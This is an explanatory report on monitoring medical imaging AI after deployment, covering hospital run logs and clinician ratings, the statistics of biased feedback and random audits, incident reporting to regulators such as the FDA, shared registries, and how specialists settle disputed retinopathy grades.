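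A week with no scans is a much clearer warning for a busy model than for a rarely used one. If scans arrive independently at an average rate of λ a week, the chance of a week with none is e^(−λ). For a model that averages 29 scans a week, that is about one in four trillion. A model that averages three scans a week will have an empty week about one time in 20, or two or three times a year, even if everything is working.

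Before Mayo expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of missing results from radiologists, whose reports had already been delayed. Many hospitals still work that way. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring frequently depends on manual and ad hoc methods such as informal feedback from users.

### Button presses on the wrong results

Run counts overestimate how much clinicians use a model, so the team also counts how often radiologists press the accept, rework and reject buttons. One week the count for the body-composition model was far above its usual range. The team traced the excess to a new user who wanted results from a model that measures kidney stones. Because of the way the viewer listed the results, this user had been pressing buttons on the body-composition output as well.

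The team explained the mistake to the user and improved its training materials. Pressing a button can allow a result into the patient's record, so the error could have affected care. It also added verdicts to the log on a model the user had not meant to judge. The team noticed only because one person had made the mistake many times, and a radiologist who pressed the wrong button once a week would probably never show up on the chart.

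Feedback can overstate a model's error rate even if every response is accurate. One radiologist told Chow and colleagues that "you often click the errors rather than the normals". Suppose a model produces 1,000 results, of which 50 are wrong, and radiologists respond to 40 of the wrong ones but only 95 of the 950 correct ones. The log will then contain 40 errors in 135 responses, an apparent error rate of about 30%, when the actual rate is 5%.

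### Corrected outlines and the case for retraining

Mayo keeps the final, human-corrected outlines for three of its outlining models. The team uses them to investigate algorithmic failures and to build a dataset for future models. At the yearly reviews, it calculates the Dice score between each model's outline and the corrected one, then checks whether the score varies with the scan settings. This could reveal a problem like the artery model's when the program finishes but draws worse outlines on one type of scan.

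Cook and colleagues do not say how many corrected outlines the hospital has kept or whether it has retrained any model on them, so their study provides no evidence that the outlines improve a model. Work in radiotherapy addresses that question more directly. Corrected outlines can also be hard to collect. An earlier Mayo paper, *Implementing Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Radiology Workflow* (Korfiatis, Kline and colleagues, 2024), reports that hospital image viewers lack good tools for correcting AI outlines and that proprietary file formats can make it hard to edit the outlines elsewhere.

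Retraining would not have fixed most of the faults that the Mayo team traced. A better nerve-fibre model would still have received no images, and the new user would still have pressed the wrong buttons. Changing only the artery model's parameters would probably not have stopped it from failing on large scans, because the scans would have been just as large. Before treating a clinician's correction as training data, an investigator should check that the model received the right images and that the clinician meant to judge its output.

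Retraining makes more sense when a model repeatedly gets one kind of scan wrong and its training data contained few such scans. Photon-counting images may be an example, because of their contrast. The published examples include no detailed investigation of an algorithmic failure, so it is hard to tell how common such cases are at Mayo. Crashes and missing runs trigger automatic alerts, but a poor outline may go unreported, so the team probably finds a disproportionate share of faults that need no retraining.

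Hospitals that buy their models can make many of the same repairs. Only the vendor can change a model's parameters, but the hospital can correct a scan description, train its staff or stop sending the model images it can't process.

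## Cardiac imaging in Montreal: what clinicians' ratings reveal about accuracy

At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians can rate any AI result as they review it, and if the rating is negative, a form prompts them to choose a reason from a fixed list. The hospital collects the ratings through PACS-AI, an open-source platform that runs imaging models on a hospital's own computers. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 weeks of these ratings. They help find faults but provide very little information about how often the models are wrong.

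### How the platform works

PACS-AI checks the hospital's image archive about once a minute and sends new scans to the models that can read them. Three models analyze angiograms, which are X-ray videos of dye flowing through the heart's arteries. CathEF estimates the left ventricle's ejection fraction, the share of its blood that it pumps out with each beat. DeepRV grades how well the right ventricle contracts, and DeepCORO-CLIP looks for narrowed arteries. When Theriault-Lauzier et al. (2024) described an earlier version of the platform, hospitals used it only for research, and the feedback dashboard was still only planned.

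The platform logs each result with its input, the model's version number and what the clinician did with the result. The version number may not be enough to reproduce an error, because the team found that the same model could give different results with different versions of PyTorch, the software library it runs on. Each model now comes with ten benchmark exams, so a hospital can check that it gets the same predictions as the developers before using the model.

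### 638 ratings in 13 weeks

In the 13 weeks to 3 August 2026, clinicians gave 638 ratings, covering 14.9% of the reports the models returned. Of the ratings, 498 (78.1%) were positive and 140 were negative. An engineer might use the right-hand column of this table to decide where to start looking.

| Reason for negative rating | Ratings | Possible first check |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a clinically relevant finding | 41 | Later test results and similar cases |
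| Disagreement over a measurement | 33 | An independent measurement |
| Unclear or verbose text | 24 | The report template or prompt |
| Wrong set of images or wrong side of the body | 19 | Routing rules and image descriptions |
| Slow result | 14 | Computing capacity |
| Other | 9 | The clinician's explanation |

Of the 140 complaints, 57 are about unclear text, wrong images or slow results. Retraining might well not fix any of these, or most of the faults recorded in Mayo's tickets and run logs.

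The 78.1% covers every model at the hospital, including some in silent mode, not just the angiogram models. If 638 ratings are 14.9% of the reports, there were about 4,282 reports. The angiogram models completed 515 runs in just under seven weeks that summer. At that pace they would have completed about 1,000 in 13 weeks, so other models probably produced most of the reports. Kadoury and colleagues don't break the ratings down by model.

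The dashboard compares the approval rate, the share of ratings that are positive, with a threshold that the hospital can set. If approval drops below the threshold, the hospital re-examines the model. With about 49 ratings a week, this alarm would be unreliable. If clinicians' underlying approval stayed at 78% and the threshold were 70%, chance alone would trigger the alarm about one week in ten. Separate alarms for each model would be based on even fewer ratings.

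### Why approval is not accuracy

Clinicians often rate a result before anyone knows the right answer. The reference standard for CathEF is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The model is useful because that scan is often unavailable during an angiogram, so a cardiologist who approves an estimate at that point is only confirming that it looks plausible. To measure CathEF's accuracy, researchers compared its estimates with echocardiograms done within seven days in 207 patients at two hospitals. Its AUC was 0.84 for detecting an ejection fraction of 50% or less, and 0.90 for 40% or less.

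Clinicians can also be wrong when they disagree with a model. In a test of DeepRV, cardiologists judged the right ventricle correctly 72.1% of the time without the model and 77.6% with it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, the AI was right in about 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. In Moscow, the reviewer sided with the radiologist more often than with the model. The value of an objection therefore depends on the task, the model and the clinician.

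Many clinicians would not expect the model to be right when it disagrees with them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. Only two said they trusted its output when it conflicted with their first impression. A "disagree" from the others may mean little more than a different first impression.

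### Between 3% and 88%

Even if every rating in Montreal is right and every negative rating means an error, the true error rate is almost unknown, because clinicians left about 3,644 of the 4,282 reports unrated. The models made 140 errors (3.3%) if all the unrated reports were correct, and about 3,784 (88.4%) if all of them were wrong.

More generally, if clinicians rate a share r of the reports and find errors in a share e of those, the overall error rate θ must satisfy:

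re ≤ θ ≤ re + (1 − r)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − r, the share of reports that clinicians did not rate, whatever the ratings are. In Montreal the gap is 85 percentage points, and it would still be 50 points if clinicians rated half of all reports.

Neither extreme is believable, but a narrower range requires an assumption about which reports clinicians choose to rate. Let k be the chance that a clinician rates a wrong report divided by the chance that they rate a correct one. There were 140 negative ratings and 498 positive ones, so the true ratio of wrong to correct reports is (140/498)/k. The same 638 ratings then fit very different error rates:

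| Clinicians' tendency to rate wrong reports | k | True error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely as correct ones | 0.5 | 36% |
| Equally likely | 1 | 22% |
| Twice as likely | 2 | 12% |
| Five times as likely | 5 | 5% |

Kadoury and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians review flagged and discordant cases more often, which suggests that k is above 1 and the error rate is below 22%. But selection can also have the opposite bias. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German radiologists who used the AI viewer for mammograms the model had marked normal, then switched to other software for the rest. A feedback button in that viewer would have collected opinions mainly on the mammograms marked normal.

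Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated biased feedback using people's satisfaction scores for language models' answers, selecting rejected answers at about twice the rate of others. The bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Approval in Montreal improved over the 13 weeks, but a change in who gave ratings or which cases they rated could have produced the same trend.

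### What a random sample adds

If the hospital chooses reports at random and experts check every one, clinicians' habits no longer affect which cases count. The usual formula for the sample size, which *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* applied to a test of imaging AI, is:

n = Z²P(1 − P)/d²

Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, P is the expected share of errors, and d is the margin of error. Setting P to 0.5 gives the largest required sample size, n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 385, the figure that *Radiographer Preliminary Image Evaluation Accuracy in Interpreting Paediatric Trauma Radiographs* used for an audit of children's X-rays.

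Suppose Montreal's experts found errors in 58 of 385 randomly chosen reports. The estimated error rate would be 15.1%, with a plausible range of 11.5% to 18.7%. That range is about 7 points wide instead of 85. The experts would need to review about 30 reports a week for 13 weeks. Clinicians were already giving 49 ratings a week, but each expert review would take much longer than clicking a rating.

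The experts must review every report in the sample. If they skip patients who never had an echocardiogram, for instance, the selection problem returns. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) write about AI judges, which are models that grade another system's output, but their reasoning also applies to human ratings. They recommend that audits include cases that nobody flagged and cases on which both sides agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. Auditors shouldn't see the earlier verdict. A hospital may also want to examine high-risk cases, but it should analyse them separately because adding them to the random sample would distort the error rate.

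*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes a random audit already in use at a Mayo Clinic laboratory, where a model looks for leukaemia cells left in blood or bone marrow after treatment. Staff check all the model's results, but a few missed cells are very hard to spot among a million others, so the laboratory re-examines 14 randomly chosen negative cases a month. Over six months that makes 84 of about 444, and the laboratory investigates if more than one of the 84 turns out to be positive. If 23 of the 444 were wrong (just over 5%), a random 84 would include one or none of them slightly less than 5% of the time. Passing the audit therefore gives 95% confidence that at least 95% of the negative results are right.

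In the first six months, senior staff who had not done the original reviews found one missed case. Its abnormal cells lacked CD5, a protein normally found on this type of leukaemia, as did the cells in five of the 13 cases that the model had missed but staff had caught during routine review. The audit therefore also suggested that the model handles cases without CD5 badly.

Small samples are much less informative about rare errors. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* tested a model that looks for blood clots in the lungs on 5,042 CT scans at a London hospital trust. Radiologists reviewed the 93 scans it had flagged and a random 107 that it hadn't. To calculate results for the full set, the team assumed that none of the unreviewed scans showed clots. Even if the radiologists had found no missed clots in the 107, the true miss rate among unflagged scans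 could have been as high as 2.8%. In the 4,842 unreviewed scans, that would be over 130 missed clots, more than the 93 scans the model flagged.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a post-release surveillance plan.

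### What a feedback form should ask

Volunteered ratings are still a good way to find faults, particularly if the form records enough detail to investigate them. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software that reads chest X-rays. The radiologists wanted a quick way to flag errors while reading, especially repeated false alarms from nipple shadows or heart monitor leads. The AI experts thought "correct" or "incorrect" was too little information and wanted to know the type of error, its location and its likely cause.

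The two groups' views were closer than this suggests. Radiologists also wanted to mark where an error was and add optional comments, and one AI expert warned that even a single extra click is too many for someone who repeats a task 100 times. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose a one-click verdict with an optional location and comment. They did not test this design, and everyone they interviewed had years of experience working with or building such systems.

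By a rough calculation, requiring the full form only after a disagreement would save the radiologists more than ten minutes a day. They read about 31 chest X-rays a day. If the form takes 30 seconds, completing one for every X-ray would take more than 15 minutes. If they instead gave a two-second verdict on each X-ray and completed the form only for disagreements, the total would be under five minutes at Montreal's disagreement rate of 22%.

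This approach makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. A busy clinician might click "agree" to avoid the questions, or not click at all. Saving the verdict before asking for a reason would at least keep the disagreement if the clinician then closed the form.

A practical form could divide the work like this:

| Information | Who provides it | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Images, output, model and software versions | The platform, automatically | Reproducing the result |
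| Agree, disagree or unsure | Clinician, one click | Finding cases to check |
| Which finding is wrong, where, and why | Clinician, after disagreeing | Separating wrong answers from slow or misrouted ones |
| Basis for the disagreement, such as another test | Clinician, after disagreeing | Judging how far to trust the correction |
| Comment | Clinician, optional | Describing causes that the list omits |

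Kadoury and colleagues argue that free text can't drive recalibration or monitoring, and they are right that software needs fixed categories to count complaints. But a fixed list covers only the problems its designers thought of, so an optional comment is worth keeping.

A technical standard for recording such verdicts is already in trial use. It comes from IHE, an organisation that helps hospital systems exchange data. *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) lets a radiologist reject a whole result, a single nodule or just the nodule's measured diameter, which removes some of the ambiguity of a "disagree" button. It has no scale for severity, which IHE says might interest developers, regulators and hospital quality teams but would be of little use to the doctors reading the images. It also doesn't specify how to check that a rejection is right, and IHE warns that this limits the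 standard's value for retraining.

### Who checks the rejections

Speakers at the European Congress of Radiology discussed that problem on 5 March 2026. Carey's (2026) news report on the session, *ECR*, describes a pilot project to let radiologists reject AI findings within their image viewer. Sergey Morozov, a consultant on medical AI, said that someone must then check the rejected findings. He wanted each hospital to have a committee with the power to investigate, retrain staff or withdraw a model.

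Some in the audience feared that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist, replied that trends matter more than individual reports. He said the model probably has a problem if a whole department keeps disagreeing with it, and that if only one radiologist does, the problem may be the radiologist. That is a sensible starting point, but the lone dissenter may be the only one who reads scans from a new machine or who doesn't defer to the model. A reviewer would have to look at the cases to find out, and radiologists who expect to be blamed may stop reporting disagreements.

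Harvey also said that radiologists may see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, and that all of these need to be collected, even though many are harmless. In Montreal, that range would mean about 16 to 33 cases a week. An expert could probably review that many, but would first have to know about them. A voluntary button will miss some, which is why one radiologist told Chow and colleagues that it was "alert reporting" rather than monitoring. PACS-AI can send discordant results for adjudication, but Kadoury and colleagues don't report how many of the 140 negative ratings an expert upheld.

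## Error reports to manufacturers and regulators

Ratings like those in Montreal help the hospital that collects them, but a fault may appear only once a year in each of 50 hospitals, too rarely for any of them to recognise it. Incident reporting is meant to bring those cases together. Staff tell the manufacturer or a regulator what happened, the manufacturer investigates, and every hospital that uses the product hears about the fault. Few such reports exist for clinical AI, and most give little information about how often a model is wrong.

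### The route out of the hospital

If the radiologist who found the nodule behind the heart wants other hospitals to know that the model missed it, she would normally start with her own hospital's incident system, where staff record anything from a fall to a wrong drug dose. The hospital's safety team reviews the entry and may contact the manufacturer. The manufacturer can examine the model and may have to send its own report to the regulator.

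If the manufacturer finds a fault, it can correct the product or withdraw it. American regulators call either step a recall, so a "recalled" AI model may only have had a software update. In Europe, manufacturers announce corrective action in a field safety notice, which national regulators publish on their websites. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that these notices deal with anything from a labelling mistake to a malfunctioning algorithm.

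Most problems never reach manufacturers or regulators. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals about medical devices of every kind. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, but only about 17% had ever reported one. Results varied widely between surveys, so both figures are rough. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* lists some likely reasons for not reporting: staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where reporting is uncommon.

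Harm is harder to trace to a tool when the tool uses AI. In *AI Safety in Health Systems*, Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) point out that clinicians don't always know which of their tools use AI. Patients and their families are often the first to notice harm, but they rarely know that a model was involved.

### Who has to report

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and institutions such as hospitals must report certain events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the rules. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries linked to its device, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it needs to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Individual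 clinicians and patients can report problems but don't have to.

These reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public database. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE in May 2026 with AEMS, a platform that also holds reports on drugs and vaccines.

In the United Kingdom, manufacturers must by law monitor their devices after sale, which includes analysing feedback from users. The Royal College of Radiologists asks hospital departments to report adverse incidents themselves, whether or not the vendor is involved, through the hospital's own system or Yellow Card, the national regulator's reporting scheme. The College defines an adverse incident as any event that caused or almost caused an injury, or that affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. A nodule that the AI missed but a radiologist caught in time fits this definition more easily than the American one,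 which depends on a death, a serious injury or a malfunction.

Since October 2024, British hospitals have also had to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays, CT scans and other images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must include the software's current version and the year the hospital installed it, which should make error reports more useful.

The European Union requires manufacturers to issue field safety notices. They will also have to report incidents through a shared database, EUDAMED, once its incident-reporting module is in use. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 regulators' databases as they stood in May 2025, when each EU country still kept its own incident records. Most of the databases didn't mark which devices used AI, because the standard systems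 for naming devices have no term for it. Anyone studying AI incidents must therefore compile a list of AI products, then search for each one by name or code.

### What the American reports contain

Reports about medical software used to be extremely rare. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports under software product codes from 2015 to 2019, or about one in every 24,000 of the 5.1 million device reports MAUDE received in that period.

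Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). In the paper's own table, the four largest product codes account for only 82% of reports, so its claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% can't be right.

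Manufacturers and others had classed 857 of the reports as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and each report either describes the death as unrelated to the device or gives no sign that the device played a part. Other reports on the monitor concern user mistakes, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. One of the injury reports involves HeartFlow, which estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan. A patient with a negative result later had serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. The company found that a human analyst's mistake had caused the wrong result.

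Few reports seem to involve a model's error. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 25 (9%) mainly concerned an error by the algorithm. Across all the reports, 16% described harm and 4% described near misses. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, and most problems with capturing data were mechanical, such as parts that moved unexpectedly or scans that stopped midway.

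Such reports appear in studies of AI because regulators authorise whole machines. According to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, 399 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices are imaging systems such as ultrasound, CT and MRI scanners. The AI inside them typically reduces noise or positions the patient. If the scanner's motor fails, the report is still counted as one about an AI device.

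Many reports also lack basic facts. Babic and colleagues compared them with reports on medical devices generally:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% figure may be too high, since the counts in the paper come to 65%, but the gap is large either way. These omissions matter more for AI than for most devices because a model's accuracy can depend on the local patients and scanners, and an investigator can't look for a local cause without knowing the location.

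### Products with no reports at all

Most AI products have never appeared in a report. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports about 36 devices, which were 5.2% of the devices it covered. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the British consultancy Hardian Health, lists 244 stand-alone AI products with no reports or recalls, including 83 that prioritize scans for radiologists to read. Babic and colleagues found two reports under the product code for those 83, so Hardian Health's count isn't exact, but two is still remarkably few.

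Hardian Health considers three explanations for the lack of reports: nobody uses these products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It favours the third, which is the most plausible for widely used products because even accurate models make some errors. However, many of those errors will be harmless or fall outside the legal duty to report, so the lack of reports doesn't prove that manufacturers are breaking the law.

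A long list of error reports may mean that a manufacturer is careful. The maker of RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system, voluntarily reported more than 90 small issues. HeartFlow's maker regularly reviews its own results and reports possible false negatives. A hospital that chose software with the fewest reports would avoid both products and could end up with one whose maker doesn't check for errors.

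Reports give some warning of recalls. Ren and colleagues followed 903 AI devices and searched for them in MAUDE and in field safety notices from 18 European countries. Manufacturers had recalled 21 of the 77 devices that appeared in either source (27%) and 22 of the 826 that appeared in neither (2.7%). Devices that appeared in either source were thus about ten times as likely to have been recalled, though some of the reports and notices may have come after the recall or because of it. More than half of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is safe.

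Wrong outputs sometimes lead to recalls. MedTech Dive covered a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause.

### Why a wrong answer makes an awkward incident report

Device reporting developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. A broken hip implant has visibly failed, but a model that misses a nodule may be working as its maker promised. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that isn't evidence of a malfunction, because the estimate also implied a 20% chance of health. If the model gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is clearly faulty. No single patient's case would reveal this fault, so incident systems, which collect single cases, can miss it.

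Harm can also result from software that works as designed. In a hypothetical case from the Royal College of Radiologists, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head scans up the queue. The product isn't meant for children, so it does nothing when a child with bleeding in the brain has a scan. The radiographer notices the bleed but assumes the AI will alert the radiologist, and the radiologist's report comes several hours late. The hospital's remedy is to send every child's head scan to the top of the queue. Reporting this event would help other hospitals far more than changing the model, which has no fault to correct.

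When a clinician catches an error, there is usually no injury to report. If a radiologist spots a nodule that the model missed, the patient gets her biopsy, and filling in a form would only delay the next patient. A useless model may lead to even fewer reports. Babic and colleagues suggest that doctors who find a product unhelpful will ignore it, and nobody regards that as a reportable event.

A report may also omit the model's version, although updates can change the model's answers considerably. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital that compared the old and new versions of software for measuring lung nodules on the same CT scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in measured size was large enough to change their follow-up. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices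 had been updated, so a missing version number could often lead an investigator to test the wrong version.

Even a complete report rarely identifies the cause of a failure. The Mayo Clinic explained its artery model's failures only by comparing them with successful runs, and someone who reports a single failure to a regulator can't make that comparison.

### Reports without a count of uses

MAUDE doesn't record how many times anyone has used a device. Without that number, the denominator, reports can't provide an error rate. The expected number of reports, R, depends on three things:

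R = U × e × s

Here U is the number of uses, e is the share of uses in which the model is wrong, and s is the share of those errors that someone reports. MAUDE gives only R. Two invented models show how misleading it can be:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Error rate | 2% | 10% |
| Errors | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of errors reported | 1 in 400 | 1 in 1,000 |
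| Reports | 100 | 5 |

Model A has 20 times as many error reports as model B, although model B is wrong five times as often. Dividing reports by the number of uses would correct for how much people use each model, giving five reports per 100,000 uses for model A and ten for model B. But it wouldn't correct for differences in how often users report errors. Model B's users report a smaller share of its errors, so it would still look only twice as bad as model A.

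The formula also shows that a lack of reports is weak evidence of a low error rate when most errors go unreported. Suppose hospitals have used a model 100,000 times and nobody has reported an error. If staff reported every error, this would be strong evidence that the error rate was below 0.003%, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of no reports. If they report one error in 1,000, the same calculation gives a limit of 3%, or 3,000 errors.

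Comparisons over time have the same weakness. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, to which the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. A larger number afterwards could mean that the AI made the system more dangerous, that more surgeons were using it, or that staff became more willing to report problems with a product they knew contained AI.

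Individual reports can still be useful. Babic and colleagues found only two reports on a system that sends patients' heart-monitor alarms to staff, but in both cases an emergency alert had failed to reach the right people. An engineer should investigate that fault after the first report, regardless of how often it occurs.

### Audits that supply the missing numbers

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits of AI against a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's outcome. Where neither is available, a hospital can use the radiologist's report or follow-up scans. The College also wants departments to track how often radiologists disagree with the AI and to check whether it keeps missing one type of abnormality.

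Its sample audit covers pneumothorax, a collection of air between the lung and the chest wall. The hospital first runs the model in silent mode and compares its answers with radiologists' reports. Experts then examine the disagreements. The hospital can calculate an "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of cases the model found and the radiologist missed, divided by all confirmed cases. After the model goes live, the hospital repeats the audit to see whether doctors in the emergency department recognise more cases.

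The method treats a scan as normal whenever the model and the radiologist both classify it as normal, so it misses any abnormality that both miss. For example, among 100 patients with a pneumothorax, radiologists might find 90, and the model might find 85 of those plus five of the ten that radiologists missed. Both would miss the other five, so the audit would confirm only 95 cases. It would put the model's sensitivity at 90/95, or 94.7%, when the true figure is 90%. Expert review of a random sample of the scans that both classified as normal would help estimate this error.

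The College gives the example of a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% between two audits, which could prompt a targeted review. If each audit had 100 cases, chance could easily explain the rise, because the 5-point difference would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. With 400 cases in each, the standard error would fall to 1.6 points and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The hospital would still have to examine the cases, since a real rise may come from the radiologists, the patients or the model.

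### Pooling results between hospitals

A small hospital may need years to collect 400 relevant cases, which is a good reason to combine results with other hospitals. The Royal College of Radiologists keeps a registry of AI products and where British hospitals use them. A department that discovers a fault can use the registry to find others with the same software. The College also suggests that hospitals ask suppliers whether they collect incidents from all their sites and tell customers about them. If a supplier doesn't, each hospital is left to discover the same faults on its own.

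The American College of Radiology has a new registry, ASSESS-AI, which Ong and colleagues describe as an attempt to capture how AI products perform after hospitals install them. According to Joyce and colleagues, participating hospitals automatically send in results for certain types of AI, then receive an analysis of their own data. By pooling the hospitals' data, the College can spot a broad trend sooner than any one hospital could.

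Automatic collection has a big advantage over voluntary reports because it can include uneventful cases, which are needed to calculate an error rate. But it doesn't establish who was right when the model and the radiologist disagree. If a registry treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer, it will count a cancer that only the model found as a false alarm. Pooling data from 100 hospitals would make the estimated error rate more precise but wouldn't correct this bias. A registry also lacks data from hospitals that don't take part, and those with the fewest staff to monitor AI are probably the least likely to join.

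### A separate system or a box on the existing form

Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, has added an AI flag to the form its staff use to report safety events. When someone ticks it, a clinician who specialises in reviewing AI, a member of the AI governance team and the people responsible for that model join the usual investigation. The reviewer records the severity, cause and remedy, and whether harm occurred or could have occurred. Complaints unrelated to safety, such as a confusing display, go into a separate log. Managers can follow both on dashboards that break events down by product, place and severity.

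When AI errors go through existing incident systems, staff don't have to learn a second system or decide in advance whether the model, the scanner or a colleague was at fault. A separate AI form would require that decision when the reporter knows least. The Royal College of Radiologists likewise tells departments to use their existing incident systems and to discuss AI errors at the meetings where they already review mistakes.

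But a flag works only if the reporter realises that AI played a part. Joyce and colleagues don't report how many events Duke's staff have flagged or missed. One of the three authors works in Duke Health's AI governance programme. A safety team could find some of the missed events by checking unflagged ones against the hospital's inventory of AI products. Software could fill in the model's version and the input automatically, as the platform in Montreal does for ratings.

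Hospitals can also count more kinds of problems as safety events. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance that, according to Joyce and colleagues, includes unsafe recommendations, worsening performance and near misses. Under that definition, the missed nodule belongs in the hospital's records even though the model didn't malfunction and the patient came to no harm. The definition wouldn't necessarily require anyone to report the miss to the FDA.

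The argument for AI-specific reporting is strongest for faults that no single event can reveal. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have made significant changes to the training data or if the conditions of use have changed. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients get similar answers, and report performance in different groups. Such updates could expose a model that gives everyone an 80% chance of disease, which even a better incident form would not reveal. However, manufacturers would decide which changes are significant, and they may not know that a hospital has started using the product on different patients. Ong and colleagues want regulators to add AI terms to their naming systems and use standard identifiers for devices and versions. That would be a smaller change, and researchers would no longer have to guess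 which reports involve AI.

These approaches complement each other. Clinicians are best placed to describe unusual cases, and the existing form is the easiest place to do it. Data on performance across thousands of patients should come from audits, registries or manufacturers' regular updates, because a busy clinician can't observe it. Both approaches depend on people's willingness to report problems. Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protection for hospitals that do so, since someone could otherwise use a frank report in a lawsuit against them.

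In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale, partly because of the limitations of monitoring after sale. An October 2025 petition had requested the exemption for products including those that detect disease or sort scans by urgency. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* also lists variable performance and the risk of false results among the FDA's reasons.

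## Diabetic eye screening: deciding who is right when specialists disagree

Audits and registries can measure a model's error rate only if someone has established the right answer for each case. In screening for diabetic eye disease, that answer usually comes from specialists who look at a photograph and often disagree. Google has published how it settled these disagreements while developing its retinal screening model, and it later reported how its system performed in Indian clinics.

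Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. Doctors call this diabetic retinopathy and grade it in five steps: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, when abnormal new vessels grow. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a vessel wall, can be hard to tell from a small haemorrhage because both look like red dots. But in an otherwise healthy eye, a microaneurysm means mild disease and a haemorrhage means moderate disease. In earlier studies, agreement between graders had a kappa of 0.40 to 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

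### Voting or talking it over

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared two ways of settling disputed grades. In a majority vote, each specialist grades the image alone and the most common answer wins. In adjudication, they discuss the image until they agree. (A cheaper form of adjudication lets a senior reader decide, but then the label depends on one person.)

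Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every image they had graded differently. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, they eventually agreed that 210 showed moderate or worse retinopathy. Working alone, each specialist had caught between 74% and 82% of those. A majority vote would have caught 185 (88.1%), and discussion added the other 25. Discussion changed the majority-vote grade for 113 images, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

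Discussion probably helps because many of these errors are oversights. Once one specialist points out a faint microaneurysm, the others can see it too. Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs, and a retina specialist examined the 193 images on which their majority vote differed from the consensus. The ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms in 36% of these. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as lens dust that looks like disease, and 16% involved confusion between microaneurysms and haemorrhages.

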